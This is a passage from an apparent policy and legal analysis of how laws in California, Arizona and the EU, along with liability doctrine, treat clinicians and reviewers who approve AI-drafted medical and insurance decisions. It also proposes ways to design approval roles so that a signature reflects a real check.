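A law could give managers a reason to listen by specifying what an approval must involve. It might require that a person take part, be competent, have enough time and information, or have the authority to overrule the AI. The main laws in California, Arizona and the European Union deal mostly with participation, competence and authority, and none sets a minimum review time. Whether the doctor with 400 drafts can comply by clicking "approve" therefore depends on how courts and regulators interpret phrases such as "independent judgment" and "meaningful" involvement.

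### California's AB 1979

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. That term covers AI whose predictions, recommendations or analyses help with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care.

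The law protects a doctor's ability to judge but doesn't require the doctor to use it. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, instead describes a duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that the provider "exercises" independent judgement. An earlier draft of the law did use that word.

The March version of the bill prohibited these organisations from using AI for any activity that required a licensed professional's judgement, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026). By late April, the bill allowed AI but set rules for clinical decisions that used it. The Medical Board of California explained that an organisation would have had to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the system's output, and that a professional exercised independent judgement when reviewing and approving a decision based on it. "Clinical decision"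 included assessing patients, educating them about their health problems, handing them over to another clinician, and other documentation that needed professional expertise. It would probably have included a draft explaining a lab result.

The April draft also set a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. The overloaded doctor approves 256 drafts a day without reading them. If the state had counted each one as a separate violation, the hospital would have risked penalties of up to $640,000 a day.

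Legislators then weakened these duties in stages. In June they replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise", according to the bill versions in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). On 2 July they deleted the rule against relying solely on the system's output and replaced the duty to ensure independent judgement with a duty to take reasonable steps towards it, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The July draft still specified penalties for licensed facilities and clinics, but the final law doesn't. It gives the state's medical boards jurisdiction over violations by physicians, lets licensing boards seek an injunction where a violation amounts to practising without a licence, and preserves other existing remedies.

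AB 1979 places the duty on organisations, so an employed doctor who approves drafts unread doesn't seem to break it, though a medical board could still discipline them for falling below the standard of care. The hospital that assigned the drafts might well break the law, but the law sets no penalty for hospitals.

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) gave legislators reasons why a formal approval might not be enough. It warned that time pressure can worsen automation bias, and cited a 2023 experiment in which clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without AI but 62% with advice from a deliberately biased model, whether or not they saw an explanation of its output. The California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill, wanted a "human in command" who makes the decision rather than signing off on the AI's.

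Opponents of the April draft included Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, and Epic, which makes medical records software. They objected that they would have to redesign or disable existing tools and create new audits and paperwork to demonstrate independent judgement. These changes would cost money, but without some such record nobody can tell whether a doctor exercised any judgement. The California Hospital Association also opposed that draft, and Farouk (2026), writing on its behalf in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, urged legislators to vote no. Its *Bill Tracker* (2026) lists the association as neutral on the final version.

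It isn't clear that the law will stop anything hospitals now do. Spokespeople for the bill's author and for the nurses gave no example of an AI tool in use that the law would prohibit, according to *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, an article in the Chinese-language US newspaper World Journal.

AB 1979 sets no minimum review time and doesn't mention batch approval, staffing or workload caps, but two of its provisions might still apply when a reviewer is overloaded. The first requires reasonable steps to preserve the doctor's ability to judge. A hospital would struggle to show it had taken them if its own logs recorded 65 seconds per draft for a task that needs three minutes. The second forbids organisations to use AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that requires a licence. If a doctor approves treatment recommendations without reading them, the software has arguably performed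 that function by itself. The hospital would reply that the doctor could have rejected any of them. That reply is fairly strong if the doctor had time to read them, but weak if the queue made reading impossible. Courts haven't yet decided between these interpretations.

The law may not cover much of a doctor's inbox. It exempts documentation and communication that don't involve professional judgement, and its definition of a clinical decision support system leaves out patient education that doesn't require a licence. A comment that a cholesterol value is normal might qualify for an exemption, but advice to start a statin should not.

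A separate California law already requires AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information to carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" the message. A doctor who approves a message without reading it doesn't meet this condition, but the approval still removes the disclaimer, so the patient can't tell that the doctor didn't read it.

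California will soon require more of a manager who dismisses an employee than of a doctor who approves an AI diagnosis. From July 2027, SB 947 (also described by Holland & Knight) will prohibit employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based on software output alone. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files or a supervisor's reviews, so merely clicking "approve" would not be enough. A similar rule for AI-drafted discharge summaries would require the doctor to compare them with the patient's chart.

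Requiring more approvals can also make overload worse. Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated diagnoses and treatment plans in psychotherapy. Opponents argued that the bill would burden clinicians with constant sign-off even on routine AI activity, according to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for following or rejecting an AI's advice.

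### Insurance denials

Insurance statutes specify more about what the reviewer must read. They govern utilization review, in which an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary and so whether to pay for it. California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved" may make that decision. A licensed eye surgeon might therefore not be qualified to refuse a heart operation.

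The clinician must decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. Any written denial sent to the treating doctor must name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number. The treating doctor can then call to ask what that professional read, which makes it a little more awkward to sign a careless denial.

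SB 1120 sets deadlines for an insurer's decision but no minimum time for the review. An insurer normally has five business days to decide on care the patient hasn't yet received, and at most 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat to their health. These limits protect patients from delay, but the cheapest way for an insurer with too few reviewers to meet them is to have each reviewer work faster.

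An overloaded reviewer who only clicks "approve" on a denial would still break the law, because nobody can consider a patient's history without looking at it. Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per case, which would be hard to defend. It is less clear whether two or three minutes would be enough, since the statute doesn't specify how closely the clinician must read.

Arizona's HB 2175, which has applied since July 2026, comes closest to banning batch approval. Before an insurer denies a claim or a request for prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity, its medical director must review the denial individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which includes nurses and contractors as well as algorithms. Signing 50 denials with one click is hard to reconcile with individual review, but a director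 who opened each file for a few seconds could claim to have complied.

Other states require less detail, and Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* describes two of them. Washington forbids insurers to rely solely on AI when they deny, delay or limit care during prior authorisation, and requires a licensed or qualified health professional to make the final adverse decision. Utah requires professionals to base their decisions on independent medical judgement instead of AI recommendations. Approving an AI decision without examining it would come closer to satisfying a rule about who makes the final decision than one that lists what that person must have considered.

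California fined Cigna $500,000 for calling claims "not medically necessary" without a physician exercising clinical judgement, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *12 payers recently fined by states*. DistilINFO's *Overview of 2025 Payer Penalties* dates the fine to September 2025. Cigna violated the state's utilization review laws, which already reserved these denials for clinicians before SB 1120, so the fine isn't clear evidence that the state is enforcing the newer provisions on AI. A fine of that size, spread over the 300,000 denials that Cigna's doctors signed in two months of 2022, would come to $1.67 each, far less than a review costs.

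Patients who sue have had a harder time. Hilton reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge in the members' case over Cigna's software granted the company partial summary judgment but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. Arizona's requirement has applied for only five months, so a regulator has had little time to find and penalise a violation.

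An insurer probably can't excuse rushed reviews by saying it had too few doctors. California's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates most health plans in the state, has taken the position that staffing shortages and operational difficulties don't excuse noncompliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The department was discussing how a plan handled disputes, not AI, but the same reasoning would apply to denials.

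### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of "high-risk" systems between the developer and the deployer. These systems include many AI medical devices, and software that triages emergency patients or sets health insurance prices. The oversight rules usually wouldn't cover a tool that only edits the wording of a doctor's letter.

Article 14 tells developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to

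- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

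A product could meet Article 14 even if no doctor pressed the override button, because the article covers what the design makes possible. Article 26 is more relevant to the overloaded reviewer. A hospital might give a doctor good training and full authority to reject any output, but only 65 seconds to review each one. Whether the hospital has complied depends on whether "necessary support" includes time. It should, because a doctor who can't find out whether an output is wrong can make little use of the authority to reject it. But the Act doesn't specify this, and a hospital could argue that support means technical help. Any breach would be the hospital's, and the fine can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

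The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act does not specify how much time they need to do this.

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year in the Digital Omnibus package postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage and insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A European hospital that gives its reviewers too little time therefore doesn't yet violate Article 26.

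### Meaningful involvement under Article 22

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is stricter about token approval. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. These exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data.

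Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and an organisation can't avoid it just by having a person approve the software's output. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that human oversight must be meaningful and not "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

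The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and said employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic, noting among other things that Uber had said nothing about their qualifications. Uber therefore had the burden of showing that its reviewers had played a real part in the decisions.

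An overloaded reviewer who clicks "approve" on an insurance denial would almost certainly fail this test. The law would then treat the decision as though no human had taken part, and the insurer would need one of the exceptions. This is a better response to rubber-stamping than punishing the reviewer, because the organisation loses the legal benefit it sought from the approval.

It may still be difficult to prove that a reviewer's involvement was only symbolic. A reviewer who accepts 999 of 1,000 outputs may not be reading them, or the software may be very good. Approval times as short as Cigna's would be better evidence.

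Article 22 also covers only some of what doctors sign. Refusing to pay for an operation significantly affects the patient, and a diagnosis that determines treatment may too, but a comment on a normal blood test doesn't. But the rule can apply before the reviewer sees anything. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same logic, an AI's risk score for a patient might count as the decision if the doctor who signs nearly always follows it.

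### The FDA's test of independent review

US device law uses a reviewer's ability to check an output for another purpose, which is to decide whether the FDA regulates the software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and similar equipment.
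2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they aren't meant to rely primarily on those recommendations.

The tool that flagged the thyroid nodule could not qualify, because it analyses ultrasound images. A program that reads a patient's chart and suggests a blood thinner might qualify if it shows the doctor the reasons for its suggestion.

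The FDA's current guidance on these conditions, issued in January 2026, recommends that the software or its labelling explain in plain language what the tool is for, what data it needs, how its algorithm works and how developers validated it. The software should also show the doctor the patient information behind a recommendation and point out any missing or unusual data that might make it unreliable. A reviewer would need roughly this information, and enough time, to do a full audit.

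The guidance considers time only when a decision is urgent. Software for urgent decisions, such as an alarm that predicts a patient is about to deteriorate, generally can't use the exclusion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. In other respects, the 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version. For example, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software merely because it gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor can accept a single recommendation with one click, without having to choose from a list of options.

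This criterion applies to the product and its intended use, so neither a doctor who approves recommendations without reading them nor the hospital violates it. A developer whose software clearly shows its sources can sell it without FDA review, even to a hospital where nobody has time to open those sources. The FDA considers the urgency of the task for which the developer designed the software, not the buyer's staffing, even though a queue of 400 drafts can leave a doctor as little time as an emergency does.

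## Who is blamed, and who pays, when an approved AI output causes harm?

A patient harmed by an AI output that a doctor approved may be able to sue the doctor, the hospital and the software's developer in the same lawsuit. The doctor is the easiest to blame because the doctor's name is on the approval. An employer or insurer usually pays, and the developer has the most ways to avoid liability.

Suppose one of the 400 drafts in the doctor's queue is for a patient taking spironolactone, a heart drug that can raise potassium. Her blood test shows dangerously high potassium, but the draft calls her results stable and tells her to keep taking the drug. The doctor approves the draft within seconds. Two days later her heart stops, and she survives with brain damage.

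### The doctor and the hospital

The patient has a strong negligence claim against the doctor. The doctor owed her a duty of care, a reasonable doctor would have looked at the potassium level, and a glance at it would probably have prevented the injury.

Causation is much harder to prove when nobody could have detected the error. Suppose an AI tool labels a cancerous thyroid nodule benign, and a doctor approves the finding without opening the scan. If a competent doctor who studied the scan would also have called the nodule benign, the approving doctor was careless, but that didn't delay treatment. The patient may then lose a lawsuit against the doctor, although a medical board could still discipline the doctor for approving the finding without looking at the scan. So signers may be least liable for the outputs that are hardest to check, and a patient harmed by one needs a claim against someone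 else.

If the doctor is an employee, the hospital is vicariously liable for the doctor's negligence. Many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors, and a hospital generally isn't liable for a contractor's negligence. Courts make exceptions when patients reasonably believed the doctor worked for the hospital.

The patient can also claim that the hospital itself was negligent, whether or not the doctor was. The hospital chose the tool and decided how many drafts each doctor would receive. Its approval log could help the patient prove that it knew, or should have known, that its doctors couldn't check them all.

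Malpractice insurance, which the employer often buys, normally covers the doctor's share. But a US insurer that pays a malpractice claim on behalf of a named doctor must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals consult before they let a doctor practise there. A payment made solely for the hospital doesn't go on the doctor's record, so two settlements of the same size can affect the doctor's career very differently.

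### The developer and superseding cause

The patient could claim that the developer was negligent, for instance because it never tested the tool on patients with abnormal potassium. She could also bring a product liability claim, which focuses on whether the product was defective. In the United States, the defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

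The doctor's approval gives the developer another argument. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, makers of drugs and medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A developer might argue that a notice telling clinicians to review every draft was a sufficient warning.

The second argument is superseding cause, the defence that a later person's failure ends the responsibility of whoever acted earlier. The developer would say that its tool only produced a draft and the doctor caused the injury by failing to correct it. But courts generally don't let a defendant escape liability because of later carelessness that was foreseeable. A driver who injures a pedestrian usually remains liable if a doctor then makes the injury worse through ordinary negligence. Developers can easily foresee that busy doctors will miss mistakes, since doctors in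 one simulation missed two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages. The defence should therefore often fail, but a developer can still raise it to delay a case or reduce a settlement.

A successful defence of this kind shifts far more of the liability than an ordinary argument about shared fault does. Suppose the patient's losses are $1 million and a jury attributes 40% of the fault to the developer, 35% to the hospital and 25% to the doctor. If each pays in proportion, the developer owes $400,000. If the doctor's approval is a superseding cause, the developer owes nothing, and the patient has to recover the full $1 million from the doctor and the hospital.

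Few, if any, malpractice judgments have tested these arguments on an AI output. Claims take years and usually end in settlement or withdrawal. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, observed that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers liable and placed the final decision with the clinician. The article is too old to show what a court would do now.

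English law doesn't allow a claim against the software itself. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how the law applies to new technology, consulted in early 2026 on a draft about harm caused by AI. The draft starts from the position that AI has no legal personality, so liability must fall on a person or an organisation. This also means a hospital can't be vicariously liable for software in the way it can for a careless employee. If neither the doctor nor the hospital was at fault, the patient may have a claim only against the developer.

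### Following the AI or overriding it

A doctor who disagrees with an AI can be blamed for rubber-stamping if they follow it and it is wrong, or for arrogance if they override it and it is right. Overriding a wrong output protects the patient but rarely earns the doctor credit, because no harm occurs.

Experiments with members of the public suggest that overriding the AI is often the riskier choice for the physician. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, showed each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios. The AI recommended standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and harm followed. Physicians who accepted advice to give standard care faced less blame than those who rejected it. Physicians who rejected advice to give non-standard care got no similar protection, even though they then gave standard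 care.

Many legal systems leave such judgements to court-appointed experts instead of a jury. An expert may know how often medical AI tools are wrong, which most jurors don't. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, ran a randomised trial to test whether the American pattern extends to those systems.

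The problem is particularly awkward in radiology, because the scan survives and anyone can look at it again once the outcome is known. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) summarises an experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues about a radiologist who missed an abnormality. Participants blamed the radiologist more if an AI had found the abnormality than if no AI had been used. They were more sympathetic when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a US journal on managed care, that people may believe AI is more accurate than it is.

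A hospital could use this finding by recording each tool's error rate before anything goes wrong. Suppose a tool flags 100 scans and 90 turn out to be normal. A radiologist who dismissed one of the other ten made a serious mistake, but jurors who know about the 90 false alarms can understand why the radiologist didn't treat the warning as decisive.

### The double-reading experiment

Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame, in a study published in Nature Health in March 2026 (preprint: *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*). The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient whose brain scan showed a bleed. An AI correctly flagged the bleed, but the radiologist concluded there was none, and the patient was seriously harmed.

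In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Nearly 75% of participants who saw the single-reading version found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 53% of those who saw the two-reading version. With about 140 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this 22-point difference is roughly 11 to 33 points, so the effect is unlikely to be zero, but its size is uncertain.

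The radiologist's conclusion and the patient's injury were the same in both versions. Participants evidently gave credit for how the radiologist had worked, which is also how the standard of care is supposed to work. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Michael Bruno, a radiologist on the team, describes liability as a possible barrier to investment in AI and to better care. If a second reading reduces the risk of liability, a hospital has a financial reason to pay for the extra time.

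Because each participant read a randomly assigned version, a short written case like this can show that changing one fact affects people's judgement, but not how often radiologists would lose in court. Real jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other before they decide, and most disputes never reach a jury. AJMC (2026) also notes in its report on the study that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality too.

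Even with two readings, more than half of the participants found a breach. In a real case, the radiologist would also have to prove that the first reading took place. A log that records only the final approval wouldn't prove this. A record of the initial opinion would, but it would also give the hospital evidence against anyone who skipped the first reading.

The risk of blame may already affect how doctors use AI. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, a review of AI in cancer care, reports that doctors prefer to use it to confirm their own work while the law remains unsettled. This protects them from blame as long as the AI's output matches their judgment, but it gives up much of the benefit of a tool that can detect what they miss.

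### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A person in a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame when the system fails, because they were the nearest human operator, though they may have had little control.

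One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly in control, stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and the information they had when they took over was confusing.

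A liability sink is the legal counterpart of a moral crumple zone. A doctor can be in a moral crumple zone without paying anything, for instance if newspapers blame them for an injury but the hospital settles the claim. A doctor can also bear legal liability for a fault that the public attributes to the software.

David Toro-Tobon and colleagues apply this criticism to medicine in a May 2026 article in the BMJ. They argue that having a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before use. The idea, which comes from engineering, lets institutions introduce AI quickly while appearing to keep it safe. But it assumes that clinicians who are already short of time can look after patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software.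 If they can't, they become responsible for the software's safety without the means to ensure it.

This argument is strongest for errors that only the developer can find, such as a tool's poor performance in one group of patients. It is weaker for the high potassium level, which was in the chart. The developer has never met the patient and may not know which drugs she takes, but the doctor knows or can quickly find out. If the law excused the doctor because the software made the first mistake, nobody who knew the patient would be accountable for the advice she received.

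Keeping a clinician answerable also has practical advantages for patients. A patient can identify the doctor from the message but may not know that AI drafted it or which company supplied the model. A doctor usually has insurance, while a small software company may have no money by the time a case reaches court.

A test that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in the 1970s helps to reconcile these positions. Under it, the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That is the doctor for one misread potassium level, the hospital for 256 unread drafts a day, since it can reduce the queue, and the developer for a mistake the tool makes in every patient with kidney disease. A court can divide fault this way if it doesn't treat the doctor's signature as settling who is responsible.

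### Lawyers who signed invented citations

The largest record of people punished for signing AI output covers lawyers and litigants who filed citations that AI had invented. By late 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of court decisions worldwide that involved material fabricated by AI. Many involved people representing themselves, so the total overstates the number of professionals. It also includes only the fabrications that somebody noticed.

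In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer who used ChatGPT for the research couldn't appear in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague signed the filing without checking the cases it cited. Judge Kevin Castel fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. The lawyers made matters worse by standing by the cases ChatGPT had invented after the court questioned them.

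Penalties have since become more severe, but judges differ about who should bear them. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer at a large firm added citations invented by ChatGPT to filings, and two colleagues whose names were on the filings didn't check the citations. Judge Anna Manasco reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She didn't sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed official ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 for a brief with invented citations but chose not to penalise the individual lawyers.

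A policy on AI can therefore protect the institution while its staff take the blame. In *Johnson* that seems fair, because the lawyers could have looked up each citation in minutes. A hospital that told its doctors to "review every draft" but gave each of them 400 a day would have a much weaker claim to the same protection.

These cases, like the ruling on the Hyatt Regency engineers, concern checks that somebody could have made. The comparison therefore counts more against doctors who approve AI-drafted lab comments without reading them than against doctors who accept an AI reading of an ultrasound that they cannot audit.

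### California's AB 2575

California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but a hospital or developer can still blame the person who failed to override the system. AB 2575, which Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced in February 2026, would have restricted that argument too.

The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) covered anyone who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" a clinical decision support system, the kind of AI that AB 1979 also covers. If a patient sued over harm from the system, these defendants could not have argued that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause. They could still have disputed causation, shown that they took reasonable precautions, or presented evidence of others' share of the fault.

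In the potassium case, a developer covered by the bill could therefore have told the jury that the doctor should have read the draft, and the jury could have reduced the developer's share to 40% or less. But the developer couldn't have used the doctor's failure to avoid liability altogether. The ban didn't apply to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians, so a doctor sued for following an AI could still have argued that a colleague's later failure to override it was a superseding cause. The bill would not have given the doctor any immunity.

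Its second half would have barred employers from retaliating against workers providing direct patient care "based solely on" their overriding or relying on the system's output. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except any policy that required them to defer to the AI. They could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law.

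In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Ortega said healthcare workers were in a "double bind" because they could be blamed for following the AI or punished for overriding it. She also said employers were pressing staff to defer to systems that might be opaque or biased, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026). According to National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the California Nurses Association, a co-sponsor, wanted to stop companies from scapegoating the worker who used the tool. The argument about liability holds even if retaliation is rare, but the argument for the employment rules depends more on how often retaliation happens, and Ortega relied mainly on what workers had told her.

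Hospitals, health plans, technology groups and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed the bill. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) argued that staff could ignore potentially life-saving warnings and that an employer who corrected them might be sued. A hospital does have to be able to respond when a nurse dismisses an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without examining the patient. The final text would have let the hospital discipline the nurse for failing to meet the standard of care, but only if it could show that this was a genuine reason and not a cover for punishing the override.

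Opponents also complained in August about extensive disclosure duties that would have required hospitals to explain each tool's inputs, training data and limitations to staff. Legislators removed those duties before the final vote. This met a reasonable objection about paperwork, but it also took away information that clinicians would need to decide when to override a tool.

The bill nearly failed in the Senate. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) records a vote of 18 to 10 in favour on 28 August, with 12 senators not voting, but passage required a majority of all 40. The Senate agreed to reconsider and passed the bill three days later.

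Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979. According to Holland & Knight, he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. To address the second objection, the bill had stated that the Commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. But the objection still has some force, because it is hard to tell whether a hospital's complaint about a nurse's care is genuine without forming some view of that care.

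It doesn't affect the ban on the superseding-cause defence, a ban that courts would have applied. Azra Bihorac notes in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that the veto message doesn't discuss that provision. Newsom praised the bill's goals and urged legislators to return to the subject. They could therefore pass the liability provision by itself without raising either of his stated objections. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, Johnson (2026) quotes the state's labour federation as saying it still has work to do on AI in healthcare.

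AB 2575 would have done little about overload even if Newsom had signed it. It would have protected workers who overrode an AI output or relied on one, but a doctor who refused to approve 256 drafts because she had no time to read them would have done neither. She would probably have needed another protection, such as a version of Texas's safe harbor for doctors.

### The EU's new product rules

The European Union has gone further than AB 2575 on developers' liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

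Most patients could still be unable to prove a defect in an opaque system, so the directive makes proof easier. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The maker may then try to rebut the presumption.

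Under the directive, a maker's liability to the injured person also doesn't shrink because a third party's act or omission, such as failing to catch the mistake, contributed to the damage. If the drafting tool was defective, the patient with high potassium could recover her full loss from its maker. The maker would then have to pursue the doctor or hospital for a contribution under national law, and would bear the risk that they couldn't pay. AB 2575, by contrast, would have let the maker use the doctor's fault to reduce its share.

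The maker can still argue that an imperfect draft isn't a defective product, since it said a doctor had to check the result. But courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, and hurried approval is a foreseeable use of a tool sold to save time. It is unknown how much weight courts will give to hurried approval.

Software already on the market stays under the old rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. Whether those rules applied to software was disputed. A hospital that only uses a tool isn't its maker. If the software worked as well as anyone could expect and a patient was injured because one doctor had 400 drafts to approve, the patient would still have to bring an ordinary negligence claim against the doctor or the hospital.

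## How can an approval role be designed so that the signature reflects a real check?

A hospital can prevent some of these injuries and lawsuits by changing what it asks the signer to do. The signature should cover only what the doctor can judge, and the hospital should allow enough time for that check and test whether the check works. Randomised trials support few of the measures below. Some come from airports, laboratories or engineering, and others rest on argument alone.

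### State what the signature covers

A button marked "approve" doesn't show what the doctor checked. A more informative form might read: "I compared the lab values in this message with the report, and its advice with the medication list. I did not check the summary of earlier visits." Missouri engineers can limit their seals in a similar way. Whether statements like this make doctors more careful is untested.

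Fixed wording for each kind of draft takes no extra time. Four tick-boxes at five seconds each would add more than two hours to a queue of 400 drafts. Some doctors would probably tick them without checking, as people did when Holstein and colleagues paid them to work independently. If a form has boxes, each should start at "not checked".

Someone else must then check what the doctor didn't, or the message must tell the patient that nobody checked it. Otherwise the wording protects only the doctor, and it may not do that either, because a doctor who marks the potassium level "not checked" on a message about potassium has probably still fallen below the standard of care.

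Reviewers also work better if they know what they are looking for. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 82 AI-graded student answers to check in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, they wanted a clear understanding of their responsibilities. Makers of medical AI often leave users' responsibilities vague. Hardian Health, a consultancy that works for such companies, complains in *Clinician in the AI Loop* that it is often unclear whether clinicians may rely on an output or must first evaluate the case independently.

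### Give each part to someone who can judge it

*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Price describes clinicians as mostly playing a "corrective role", in which they look for errors, adjust for the patient's situation and identify bias. A doctor who knows the patient is well placed to adjust for the patient's situation, but can rarely detect bias from one case. Price gives the example of a pneumonia detector that worked at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of that hospital's surroundings.

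Price therefore wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles. In an interview with Michigan Law, he said that explaining results kindly and double-checking their accuracy are different jobs. For an AI-drafted discharge summary, the treating doctor could check the account of the illness and the follow-up plan, while a pharmacist checked the doses. The hospital would have to test whether the tool makes more mistakes for some groups of patients.

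*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes a similar division. Developers would define the tool's intended use, document its limits and validate updates. Hospitals would handle purchasing, local testing, training and monitoring, and clinicians would interpret the output for the individual patient. The proposal is supported only by argument, but it assigns each party work that it has the information to do.

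Dividing the work takes staff time. If 20 drafts a day contain advice about medicines and a pharmacist needs two minutes for each, the checks add 40 minutes of work a day. One person should also read the finished message, because two parts can each look right and still contradict each other.

### Set the volume from measured review time

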